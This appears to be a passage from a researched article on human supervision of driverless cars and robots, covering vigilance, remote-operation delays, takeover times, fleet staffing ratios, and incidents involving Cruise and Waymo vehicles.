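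Ahlström and colleagues call these results a best case because the operators were on board and their employer had picked them for their health and dedication. They also caution that the glasses record only where people look, so operators may have seen some of the side traffic in their peripheral vision. Even so, the finding undermines any policy that assumes rested operators are attentive.

Operators in other workplaces report more fatigue. In a survey of driverless-taxi test operators, *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* found that 43.8 percent felt bored and tired after an hour. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) predicts underload, boredom and loss of skill among Swedish train drivers as their job shifts toward monitoring, though that part of the report is a desk analysis without measurements. Some people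 are tired before their watch begins. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes naval personnel who deploy and monitor autonomous vehicles at sea before searching the seabed images for threats.

*What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (2026), a review of remote vehicle operation, warns that fragmented attention, delay and a changed task make remote operation a different job from sitting in the car. Some companies nevertheless plan to have one person supervise more than 30 vehicles.

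### What the remedies cost

Shortening watches is the remedy with the longest record of success. In one experiment with Mackworth's clock, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced missed signals and the slowing of reactions. But someone else has to cover those interruptions, which take up about a tenth of the watch. Alternating half an hour on duty with half an hour off doubles the staff needed for each seat, unless they can do other useful work in between. After each handover, the new person also has to work out what is going on. After the Tempe crash, Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. That may help with fatigue, but it is far longer than the half hour in which Mackworth saw performance fall, and even a one-hour limit would not have ended the fatal trip before the crash.

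Employers can also insert test events so that targets seem less rare. Airports do this by projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only one image in ten contained a T. When the researchers added 50 images that all contained a T and gave feedback after each of these, the students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms.

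But when students had to look for both T and O, practice with one did little to help them find the other. Test events for a robotaxi worker would therefore have to resemble the hazards that matter, and the most dangerous hazard may be one that nobody thought to include. Tests also take time, and in Becker and colleagues' first experiment they made up one image in six. On a live feed, a worker might also mistake a fake pedestrian for a real one and stop a car in traffic.

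Results on false alarms conflict. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier method, which inserted bursts of frequent targets, raised both detection and false alarms. For the hypothetical clip reviewer, a rise in the false-alarm rate from 2 to 3 percent would add about 10,000 false flags. A second viewer might do as well as inserted tests, though adding one doubles the viewing time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test images did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

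Gaze monitoring would have detected the Tempe driver's glances at her phone. Uber later installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away from the road for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. SAFER, a Swedish research center, has explored adapting such systems to remote operators. This is difficult because the screen a remote operator should be watching changes from moment to moment, whereas a car's driver has one road to watch.

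A gaze-tracking camera also can't detect whether someone understands what they are looking at. Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which software showed searchers which parts of an image they hadn't looked at, but the searchers didn't search more thoroughly or miss fewer rare targets. Gaze monitoring puts workers under constant surveillance, and the employer has to pay somebody to act on the reports. Waymo's fatigue program combines real-time vigilance checks with additional tasks and flexible scheduling. Added tasks may relieve boredom, but they also draw attention away from the feed.

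People don't have to watch continuously if the machine alerts them when they are needed. Volvo had equipped the Tempe car with a collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber switched both off whenever its own software was driving. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and automatic braking alone would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

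Alerts have to be right often enough for people to heed them. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites evidence that an aid less than about 70 to 75 percent reliable may be worse than none. Overall accuracy can also mislead when hazards are rare. A detector with the same error rates as the hypothetical clip reviewer would classify 98 percent of clips correctly, yet nearly all its alerts would be false. Making it less sensitive would reduce these interruptions, but it would miss more hazards.

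The machine cannot alert the supervisor to something it has failed to detect, whatever its alert settings, and automation bias makes the supervisor less likely to look for it.

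## Can a remote person intervene in time?

A supervisor who notices a hazard still has to do something about it before the machine gets there. The time this takes is a sum:

*time to detect the problem + delay to the screen + time to gain situation awareness + time to decide + delay back + time for the machine to act*

Either the machine or the person can detect the problem. The other delays occur in both cases, and the vehicle keeps moving during all of them.

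A car at 40 km/h travels 11.1 meters a second. If signals take 0.5 seconds to make the round trip between car and supervisor, the car travels 5.6 meters in that time. If the supervisor needs three seconds to understand the scene and choose a response, the car covers another 33 meters, for a total of 39 meters before braking begins. Hard braking on a dry road adds about 9 meters. The supervisor therefore cannot stop the car before it reaches an obstacle less than 48 meters ahead, even if detecting the obstacle took no time. At 65 miles an hour, the car would travel 102 meters during the same delays and about 60 more while braking.

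The person accounts for six-sevenths of the delay in this example. Removing the half second of signal delay would save 5.6 meters, while halving the time the person takes to respond would save almost 17. Signal delay has still received much of the attention, perhaps because companies can state it as a single number.

### What the companies reported

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office that resulted from his letters to seven developers, gives these one-way figures in milliseconds.

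| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US centers | 150 | Not published |
| Waymo, centers abroad | 250 | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 | Not published |
| Motional, car to worker | 300 | Not published |
| Motional, worker to car | 80 | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | None provided | None provided |

Doubling a one-way delay can give the wrong round-trip time, because video takes longer to reach the worker than a short instruction takes to return. At Motional, the video takes 300 milliseconds and the instruction takes 80, for a round trip of 380. Waymo's figures are medians, so half of its messages take longer, and the medians don't show how much longer. If May Mobility's worst-case delay occurred in both directions, a car at 40 km/h would travel 11 meters during the signal delay alone.

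The connection may also be worse in places where driving is difficult. In *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026) drove a car around Modena, Italy, while it sent video over a 5G network and a separate roadside radio system. The 5G link delivered nearly all its data on most of the route, but the share delivered often fell to about 90 percent in narrow built-up streets and at complex intersections, where a remote driver would especially want a clear picture.

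### Why delay hurts steering most

A driver steers by continually turning the wheel, seeing how the car responds, and correcting. When video reaches a remote driver late, the driver sees no response at first, turns further, and then has to undo the excess, so the car weaves. Operators of early remote-controlled arms avoided this by making a small move and waiting to see the result, but a remote driver in traffic doesn't have time to wait.

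Researchers disagree about how much delay a remote driver can tolerate. Markey's office cites a 2019 study for the claim that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Other limits rest on weaker evidence. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Provost, Hawlader and colleagues, 2026) repeats a finding from a 2002 paper on multiplayer games, that performance starts to suffer at 100 milliseconds and becomes unacceptable after 500. It also cites a recommended maximum of 170 milliseconds from a 2007 review of remotely operated robots. None of these numbers is a tested safety limit for a modern car on a public road.

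They developed a better way to measure the delay. They fixed motion sensors to a remote steering wheel and to the wheel of a parked car in Luxembourg. When the car's wheel moved, a light came on in front of its camera, and a sensor on the operator's monitor recorded when the light appeared on screen. The median time from turning the remote wheel to seeing the effect was 498 milliseconds over 5G and 516 over 4G.

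The network caused only about 25 of those milliseconds. Provost and colleagues attribute roughly 120 to the camera and 270 to the car's steering mechanism, though they estimated both by subtracting the parts they could measure. A faster network would barely have helped on this car. The result also casts doubt on comparisons between companies, because a figure that covers only transmission could be very low even if the operator waits half a second to see the car respond.

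The measured delay also depends on how a team defines the start of a movement. An earlier device from the same group measured a delay of nearly 800 milliseconds between the two steering wheels alone. The newer one measures just over 300, mainly because it registers the wheel's first motion instead of waiting for the wheel to pass a fixed point.

Cauchi and colleagues measured only the video delay. In the laboratory, their camera, software and screen took 150 to 160 milliseconds, and the network would add up to about 20. The total exceeds the 100 to 150 milliseconds they give as the usual target, even without the time needed to send a command back and for the steering to respond. They conclude that remote driving is feasible in real cities, but their measurements support only the more modest conclusion that the network need not be the main obstacle.

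The US Air Force's Predator drones had a longer delay when flown by satellite, so the Air Force divided the work. Crews near the runway handled takeoff and landing over a direct radio link, and crews in the United States took over once the aircraft was in the air, where a late correction mattered less.

Tesla deals with delay by limiting speed. Its remote operators may drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour, or 4.5 meters a second. At that speed, a car travels 2.2 meters during a half-second delay, then about another 1.5 meters while braking. The limit is sensible for moving a stranded car out of the way, but two meters is still enough to reach somebody standing near the bumper. Tesla didn't give Markey's office a typical or worst-case delay, so outsiders can't calculate how far its cars move before an operator's command takes effect.

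### Advice to a stopped car

A limit on delay for remote steering does not apply to remote assistance. If a worker tells a stopped car which lane some cones have closed, a 300-millisecond delay makes the car wait 300 milliseconds longer. The delay can't make the worker overcorrect, because the worker isn't correcting a movement. Markey's office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified the delay at which remote assistance becomes dangerous.

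No single number can capture the danger of a delay, because it depends on how quickly the remote worker's answer goes out of date. An answer such as "the left lane is closed" may stay true all night. Xie and colleagues studied questions whose answers can change within seconds, such as whether to merge in front of another car. For these questions, the worker's thinking time matters as much as the network delay, and the car has to check that the answer still holds. Zoox told Markey that its cars would not act on outdated guidance that conflicted with what was on the road.

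The predictive map that Xie and colleagues designed for such questions works best when the delay is very short. Its ninefold cut in collisions came in a simulated right turn with a total delay of 200 milliseconds. At 400 milliseconds, the map reduced collisions only from 97 percent of trials to 73 percent. These rates are high because the researchers set up each trial as a conflict with another vehicle, so they are a poor guide to collision rates in ordinary traffic. More seriously, the delay was supposed to include the human response, and nobody can read a question, study a map and answer in 0.4 seconds.

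### How long people take

Most measurements of how quickly people respond come from drivers sitting in automated cars. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found that drivers took an average of about 2.7 seconds to respond to a request to take over. Many of those studies staged an emergency, which makes people hurry. Timing also usually stopped when the driver first touched the controls or braked, which doesn't prove that the driver understood what was happening on the road.

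Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long drivers take to resume control when there is no emergency. In a simulated motorway drive, 26 drivers took back control when asked, at their own pace. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and about 6.1 seconds when they were reading a magazine. The slowest response without the magazine took nearly 26 seconds.

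A car at 40 km/h travels about 51 meters in the median response time and 286 meters in the slowest. A company that designs for the typical response therefore makes no allowance for the people most likely to respond too late. An average can hide these slow responses. If nine workers answer in two seconds and the tenth takes 12, the mean is only three seconds. The company needs to know how long the slowest 1 or 5 percent of responses take, including the time a request waits for a free worker.

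Regaining awareness can take longer than regaining control. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), 34 people watched animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane road. After each clip, they placed the surrounding cars on a map and judged the cars' relative speeds. Their placements stopped improving after about 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but their judgments of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

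These participants were closer to remote workers than most drivers in takeover studies are, because they watched a monitor and couldn't feel the road. But they weren't trained operators, and they had to reconstruct the whole scene. A remote worker can often answer a narrow question, such as one about a set of cones, without knowing how fast every car is going. Deciding whether a car may merge does require those speeds, and in that case the three seconds in the worked example would be an underestimate.

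### When no request arrives

All these times start when the person learns that something is wrong. Waymo's assistants only answer requests, so if a car misreads a scene with high confidence and sends no request, they aren't alerted to the mistake. Someone must already be watching, or a passenger, a police officer or another system must report the problem.

The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023 involved both this problem and too little time for a remote person to intervene. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its handling of the crash, and the engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the event from the car's data. At about 9:29 p.m., a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a green light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing against the signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked too late and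 hit her at nearly 19 miles an hour.

The car stopped with the woman underneath it. Its software had detected a collision but classified it as a side impact, and Cruise had programmed its cars to clear the lane after a side impact. The car dragged her forward about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles an hour, before it detected a problem with its wheels and made its final stop. A side camera captured her feet and lower legs from the impact to the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not identify them as part of a person.

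The car alerted the remote center and sent a three-second video that showed the impact but not the dragging. A longer clip arrived about three minutes later, but it did not show the dragging either. The first footage available to remote staff suggested that the car had hit someone and stopped.

Even with perfect live video, a remote supervisor would probably have been too late to intervene, because the car moved 20 feet in only a few seconds. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver at the wheel would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

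It could have helped to require the car to stay still after any serious impact until a person had looked around it. The worker could then have taken a minute without the car moving and making the injuries worse. Under such a rule, a car with a scratched door might block a lane while it waits, but the person checking it wouldn't need to act fast. Cruise also chose a software fix, recalling 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they behaved after a collision.

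Cruise made matters worse by failing to tell officials clearly about the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about it before the company met officials the next day, according to Quinn Emanuel. Cruise's representatives tried to show the officials a video, sometimes over a faulty internet connection, but did not describe the dragging aloud. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later.

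### The freeway closures of 2026

Waymo's cars had trouble with freeway closures for months before California banned them from its freeways. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in July with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists six times in April when cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

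SFist (2026) reported that a passenger in one May case, Elliot Slade, had posted a video showing a remote operator taking over the car before it went through the cones. Waymo says its assistants do not drive its cars, so Slade may have seen a worker giving advice. The video does not establish what the worker could see or whether any advice related to the closure.

Waymo's remedy included software that better recognizes closures and slows the car when it may be in one. The company also made changes to allow "more Remote Assistance capability" after a car has mistakenly entered a closed zone. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels 290 meters in the ten seconds that a remote worker might need to understand the scene, past people who may be standing on the pavement. Slowing the car matters more than the assistance because it gives the worker time.

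The cars returned to freeways on 25 June, and the problem recurred in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In the best-known incident, on 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo said the closures caused no collisions or injuries.

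Public accounts of the 5 November incursions don't establish whether any of the three cars requested help, whether a remote worker saw the cones, or whether anyone sent an instruction. They are not evidence that remote workers caused the incursions or ignored them. But the extra capability that Waymo had announced in July did not keep the cars out, and nobody has shown that it got them out sooner.

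More is known about an incident the following day, when highway patrol officers on Interstate 280 were holding back traffic so that workers could clear debris and a Waymo car tried to get around them. The officers blocked it with their vehicles. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that the patrol had not communicated with Waymo about the incident. The officers understood the hazard best, but in the seconds available they could stop the car only by blocking it.

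*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. By the end of the month, it had no other fix for the closed-lane problem.

Remote staff might do more good before a car reaches a closure than after it enters. If several cars are heading for the same closed lanes minutes apart, a worker who understands the first car's mistake could close that stretch of road to the rest of the fleet. A person can do this well in minutes, but only if someone finds out about the first car.

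Another Waymo recall that November concerned a car that followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, then apparently lost track of the officer when something temporarily blocked its view. A collision followed, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A person would remember that the officer was still there, but a remote worker who joined at that moment might have thought nobody was directing traffic.

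### When stopping is the danger

Designers know that people respond slowly, so they usually have the car enter a minimal risk condition, meaning it stops and travels no farther while it waits for the worker. Several companies told Markey that their cars also do this, typically by pulling off the road, when the connection to remote staff fails or becomes too slow.

The solution works only if the car determines that it should stop and has a suitable place to do so. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers Waymo cars that, on faster roads, might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. If a car stops in a freeway lane, the drivers behind it are still traveling at 65 miles an hour.

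*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of stops that created new problems. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once and blocked narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach. During severe weather in Austin, cars that had pulled over for safety partly blocked traffic, including near a ramp. A delivery robot got in the way of a fire truck. Because the cases come from news stories, hearings and official complaints, they show that such stops happen but not how often, and they leave out stops that prevented harm.

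According to the reconstruction of the Cruise crash, the car was right to stop at first, and the woman was injured further when it moved again to find a better place to stop. Tandon and colleagues also list this crash, but in one passage they blame the sudden stop for the additional harm. Before pulling over, as before any other maneuver, the car needs to know what is around and beneath it.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that a stop should have to meet a minimum standard to qualify as a "minimal risk condition". He was writing after Waymo cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes during a San Francisco power cut. In his view, a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a proper minimal risk condition while it waits for remote help qualifies as "level 4", the industry's term for a vehicle that needs no human fallback within its intended conditions.

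A minimum standard would discourage companies from counting every halt as a success, but a car would still have to judge whether a spot met it. Tandon and colleagues want cars to recognize officers' gestures and spoken instructions, and they want remote staff to guide a car when its own rules can't find a good place to stop. If an ambulance is already waiting behind the car, that guidance has to arrive within seconds, so a slow human response can cause harm even though stopping was meant to prevent that.

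## How many machines can one person supervise?

How long a machine waits for help also depends on how many others the same person is supervising. Fan-out, the usual estimate of how many machines one person can handle, is based on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a machine performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the person needs to work out what is wrong and fix it.

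*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

Suppose a delivery robot runs for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of help. While it runs alone, the operator has time to help five others, so the fan-out is 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6. But supervising six robots would keep the operator busy every minute, and it would work only if the robots needed help one at a time, in perfect rotation. If two need help at once, one has to wait, and the operator has no spare time to catch up.

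*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) traces the idea of fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise, to Olsen and Wood, whose volunteers directed simulated robots in a search task. Returns diminished beyond about eight robots, though Olsen and Wood thought this limit depended heavily on the task. In *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone inspection, pilots had to attend to each drone about once every 263 seconds. Replanning a route took them about 51 seconds, flying by hand about 38, and relaunching a recharged drone about 5. Those times imply a fan-out of around ten.

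### What waiting does to the estimate

The basic formula assumes that the operator notices every problem at once and is always free to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a machine spends waiting:

*fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem. Switching attention also takes time, which counts as interaction time, because the operator must recall what the machine was doing before solving anything. If the operator of the delivery robots needs 30 seconds for that, the fan-out falls from 6 to 5. If each robot also waits half a minute to be noticed and a minute in the queue, it falls to 10 ÷ 4 + 1 = 3.5, so the operator can supervise three robots.

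Cummings and Mitchell tested 12 people, most with military or flying experience, who each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defenses. The drones flew themselves, and the participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened. In three groups the participants armed and fired the weapons, while in a fourth group the computer did so unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds.

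Operators took an average of 82 seconds to deal with a drone's problem. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue and 264 seconds while the operator wasn't working on anything, which the researchers took to mean that the operator hadn't noticed the problem. The simulation ran several times faster than a real mission, so these times don't transfer to real drones, but unnoticed problems accounted for well over half of the waiting time in both quiet and busy sessions.

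Including the delays cut the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 percent in the busy sessions. Even the group with the veto, which had the least to do, lost 36 percent. In another group, the computer highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. The participants became so absorbed in rearranging the schedule that they neglected the drones, and their queues were as long as those of people who had only a table of times. Each group had only three people, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the experiment suggests that a planning aid can use up the attention it was meant to save.

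A simpler rule, which limits operators to being busy 70 percent of the time, leads to a similar reduction. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse above that level. Four of the hypothetical delivery robots would keep their operator busy 67 percent of the time and five would take 83 percent, so the rule would allow four.

### Delivery robots

Woowa Brothers, which runs delivery robots in Seoul, says one operator can now supervise more than 20 of them, up from two or three when the service began two years earlier. The Korea Times reported the company's figures, and *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) repeats them from the newspaper.

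Over the same period, human interventions per delivery fell to about one-eighth of the original number. If deliveries and interventions each take as long as before, the basic formula gives an eightfold rise in fan-out, to between 16 and 24. The company's claims are therefore at least consistent with each other.

The robots also cover 99.2 percent of their distance without intervention. This figure can't be used to estimate staffing, because a robot wedged against a curb can occupy an operator for minutes without covering any distance. The remaining 0.8 percent therefore doesn't imply that one person could supervise 125 robots.

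Serve Robotics, an American operator, announced in December 2026 that new navigation software had cut interventions by a third. That would let each supervisor handle 50% more robots if the remaining interventions took no longer on average than before. The gain would be smaller if the software eliminated the easy cases first, as happened at Motional.

### The control room as a queue

At a robotaxi company, any free agent takes the next request, rather than supervising a fixed set of cars, so the number of agents needed depends on how many requests arrive and how long each takes. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Axios reports that half of the agents worked in Arizona or Michigan and half in the Philippines.

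Suppose every car needed an answer once an hour and each answer took 30 seconds. The 3,000 cars would send 50 requests a minute, which would keep 25 agents busy on average. If each answer took two minutes, the work would need 100 agents. With only 70, the queue would grow by 15 requests every minute.

Pooling agents works well when cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a fallen branch or a badly parked truck, because the requests are spread out over time. If 25 agents are busy on average, chance alone would hardly ever produce 45 requests at once, so 70 agents would seem more than enough.

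The companies argue that small teams are enough because their agents only answer requests. By that reasoning, a ratio of one agent to 43 cars doesn't mean that one person can supervise 43 cars at once. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* treats the ratio as support for Waymo's position that its software does the vast majority of the driving.

Waymo's other figures also show that the agents can't be secretly driving the cars. Seventy agents on duty at all times work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars provided more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if the agents never paused, they could spend an average of at most about 106 seconds on each ride.

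### The number nobody will give

The same figures are not enough to calculate how often the cars need help. If each request takes 30 seconds, 106 seconds is enough for three or four requests on every ride. But the agents might answer only one request every 20 rides and spend most of their shift waiting. Senator Edward J. Markey's office says that all seven companies he asked refused to tell him how often their remote staff intervene.

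Without that number and the average length of a request, outsiders can't calculate how busy the agents are or how large a company's fleet could grow before queues form. They also can't estimate the danger from mistaken answers. If one answer in 10,000 were dangerously wrong, a million requests a week would produce 100 such answers, while 10,000 requests would produce one.

The gap matters more as fleets grow. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). At February's ratio of agents to cars, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 agents on duty. It would need fewer if each car requested help less often, but nobody outside the company can check whether that is happening.

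### When many machines ask at once

Even a published average would not show the most dangerous case, in which one cause makes many machines request help at once. Spread over a day, 1,500 requests amount to about one a minute, and a manager looking at daily averages would hardly notice them. If all 1,500 arrived together, 70 agents would take about 11 minutes to clear them at 30 seconds each, or about 43 minutes at two minutes each, assuming that every agent was free and no new requests arrived.

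*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots, uses measurements of one robot to estimate that ten would take up between 8.5 and 31 percent of an operator's time, depending on the task. It cautions that these averages give no upper bound on how many alerts could arrive at once or how long a robot could wait. Waiting can be more dangerous for a robotaxi than for a laboratory robot, because the robotaxi may have stopped in the middle of an intersection.

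Queueing theory supports the concern. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models a remote center for driverless cars in which each car that needs help creates a batch of jobs. Batch size affected the center's performance more than how often batches arrived. Each batch in the model came from a single car, but a city-wide failure can produce a far larger one.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

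A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights there. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent and wait for it before going. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Waymo detected dark traffic signals as early as noon, and for several hours its cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 p.m. it began sending some cars back to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, agents took longer to answer, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

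Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and that state rules classify as needing outside help. In more than 96 percent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo stressed that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars also successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals.

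The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA)'s account of a hearing on 2 March 2026 gives a figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which can't be the number of separate cars because only 829 were there and some stopped more than once. It also lists at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

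People trying to report these problems also had to wait. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie contacted the company's leadership directly and, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, asked it to take its cars off the streets. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the emergency department, said city responders had to move many of the cars, but Waymo knew of only two that they had moved.

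The blackout shows how an average can mislead. Spread evenly over 11 hours, 1,593 stops come to fewer than three a minute. If each took an agent two minutes, about five agents could have handled them all. The requests must have come in a burst, taken much longer than two minutes each, or far outnumbered the recorded stops, which leave out every car that got an answer within two minutes. Waymo has not published the number of requests or the waiting times, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed.

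Delays can also cause more delays, because stopped cars add to congestion, which can trap other cars and lead to more requests. Writing soon after the blackout, Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. An agent who answers a request from the car at the back of such a line can't get it moving until somebody frees the one in front. Smith speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would cause.

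Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode was an "operational management failure", not a failure of the cars' software. The timing supports this description, since nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. Waymo told the city that it had kept operating so that riders could reach their destinations. But the cars' rule for requesting confirmation also contributed, because it turned one event into many separate requests.

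Waymo apologized at the hearing, and a sudden rise in requests about dead signals now triggers an internal alert. Staff can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context so that they send fewer requests. The company has also given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

Marking an area is the most promising change because one human decision can replace hundreds of identical answers. But cars then cross more dark intersections without a human check, so the change is an improvement only if most of those checks were unnecessary. The 7,000 successful crossings are some evidence that they were, though Waymo did not report how many involved a remote agent.

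In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules that would guarantee backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure. At the hearing, Waymo would not tell the city when it would be able to respond faster. Earlier, in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), its lawyer had told a judge that the number of stopped cars was confidential. The company released the count of stops three weeks later.

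A fix for dark signals doesn't address other events that can stop many cars at once. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that holiday gridlock in July 2026 drained the batteries of idling Waymo cars, which then blocked traffic for hours. More remote agents could not have recharged them. The company needed people on the street, and having too few of them can also cause delays.

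### Choosing whom to help first

*FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that ranks requests from a fleet of cars when there are more than the operators can handle. Each car sends a short message containing the local map, the objects it has detected and its planned path. The system returns a written explanation and an urgency score, where 0 means a safe and efficient plan, 5 a safe but inefficient one and 10 an immediate danger. The explanation is meant to help an operator understand an unfamiliar car's situation faster.

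The researchers compared the system's scores with scores that people had checked. They counted a failure whenever the system rated a case as less urgent than the checked score, or as more urgent by over two points. It failed in about 12 percent of cases, against 15 percent for the general-purpose model they had built it on and just under 14 percent for the best of the other models. They tested it only on recorded driving scenes, without operators, so nobody knows whether it would help in a real control room.

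It also took an average of 4.4 seconds to respond, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 49 meters. This delay makes it better suited to sorting stopped cars than to catching a dangerous maneuver. Like the predictive map from Xie and colleagues, it can't warn of anything the car has failed to detect.

The system evaluates each car's plan separately, so in a blackout it might rate a car stopped at a dark signal as safe but inefficient, even with an ambulance stuck behind it. A useful ranking would have to account for who is waiting behind each car and which car is holding up the rest. Even a perfect ranking would not reduce the total work. If 70 agents face 1,500 requests that take 30 seconds each, the last car waits about 11 minutes whatever the order.

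## When a machine asks a person to decide, how good is the answer?

An agent who is free and answers quickly may still give the wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked for help. An agent gave a one-word answer, and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding.

### The Austin school bus

The NTSB gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes each way. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

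Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver went by in the lane to the Waymo car's right. The worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car and the car behind it then passed the bus with its stop arms still out, and nobody crashed.

The NTSB has not explained the worker's answer. It has not published what the worker could see, how long the worker looked, or whether the video was late. Senator Edward J. Markey's office has asked whether a slow connection delivered outdated information. Waymo's median delay for its US centers is short, but the connection could still have been slow that morning.

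The layout of the road suggests two other explanations, though investigators have endorsed neither. The first three cars drove between the bus and the Waymo car, so they may have briefly hidden the lights and stop arms. The worker may also have seen other drivers going past and assumed the bus wasn't loading.

The wording of the question makes the error harder to diagnose. It covers both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. A worker could answer "No" either because they thought it was another kind of bus or because they recognized the school bus but thought its signals were off.

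Waymo's software already had trouble with school buses. In a letter published by NHTSA, the Austin school district counted 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman quotes the company's explanation for a December 2025 recall: after yielding to a bus, a car could move off because its software had determined that the car was in the way. Koopman objects that in many of the videos the cars never visibly stopped. The NTSB hasn't said how many of the other cases involved a remote worker.

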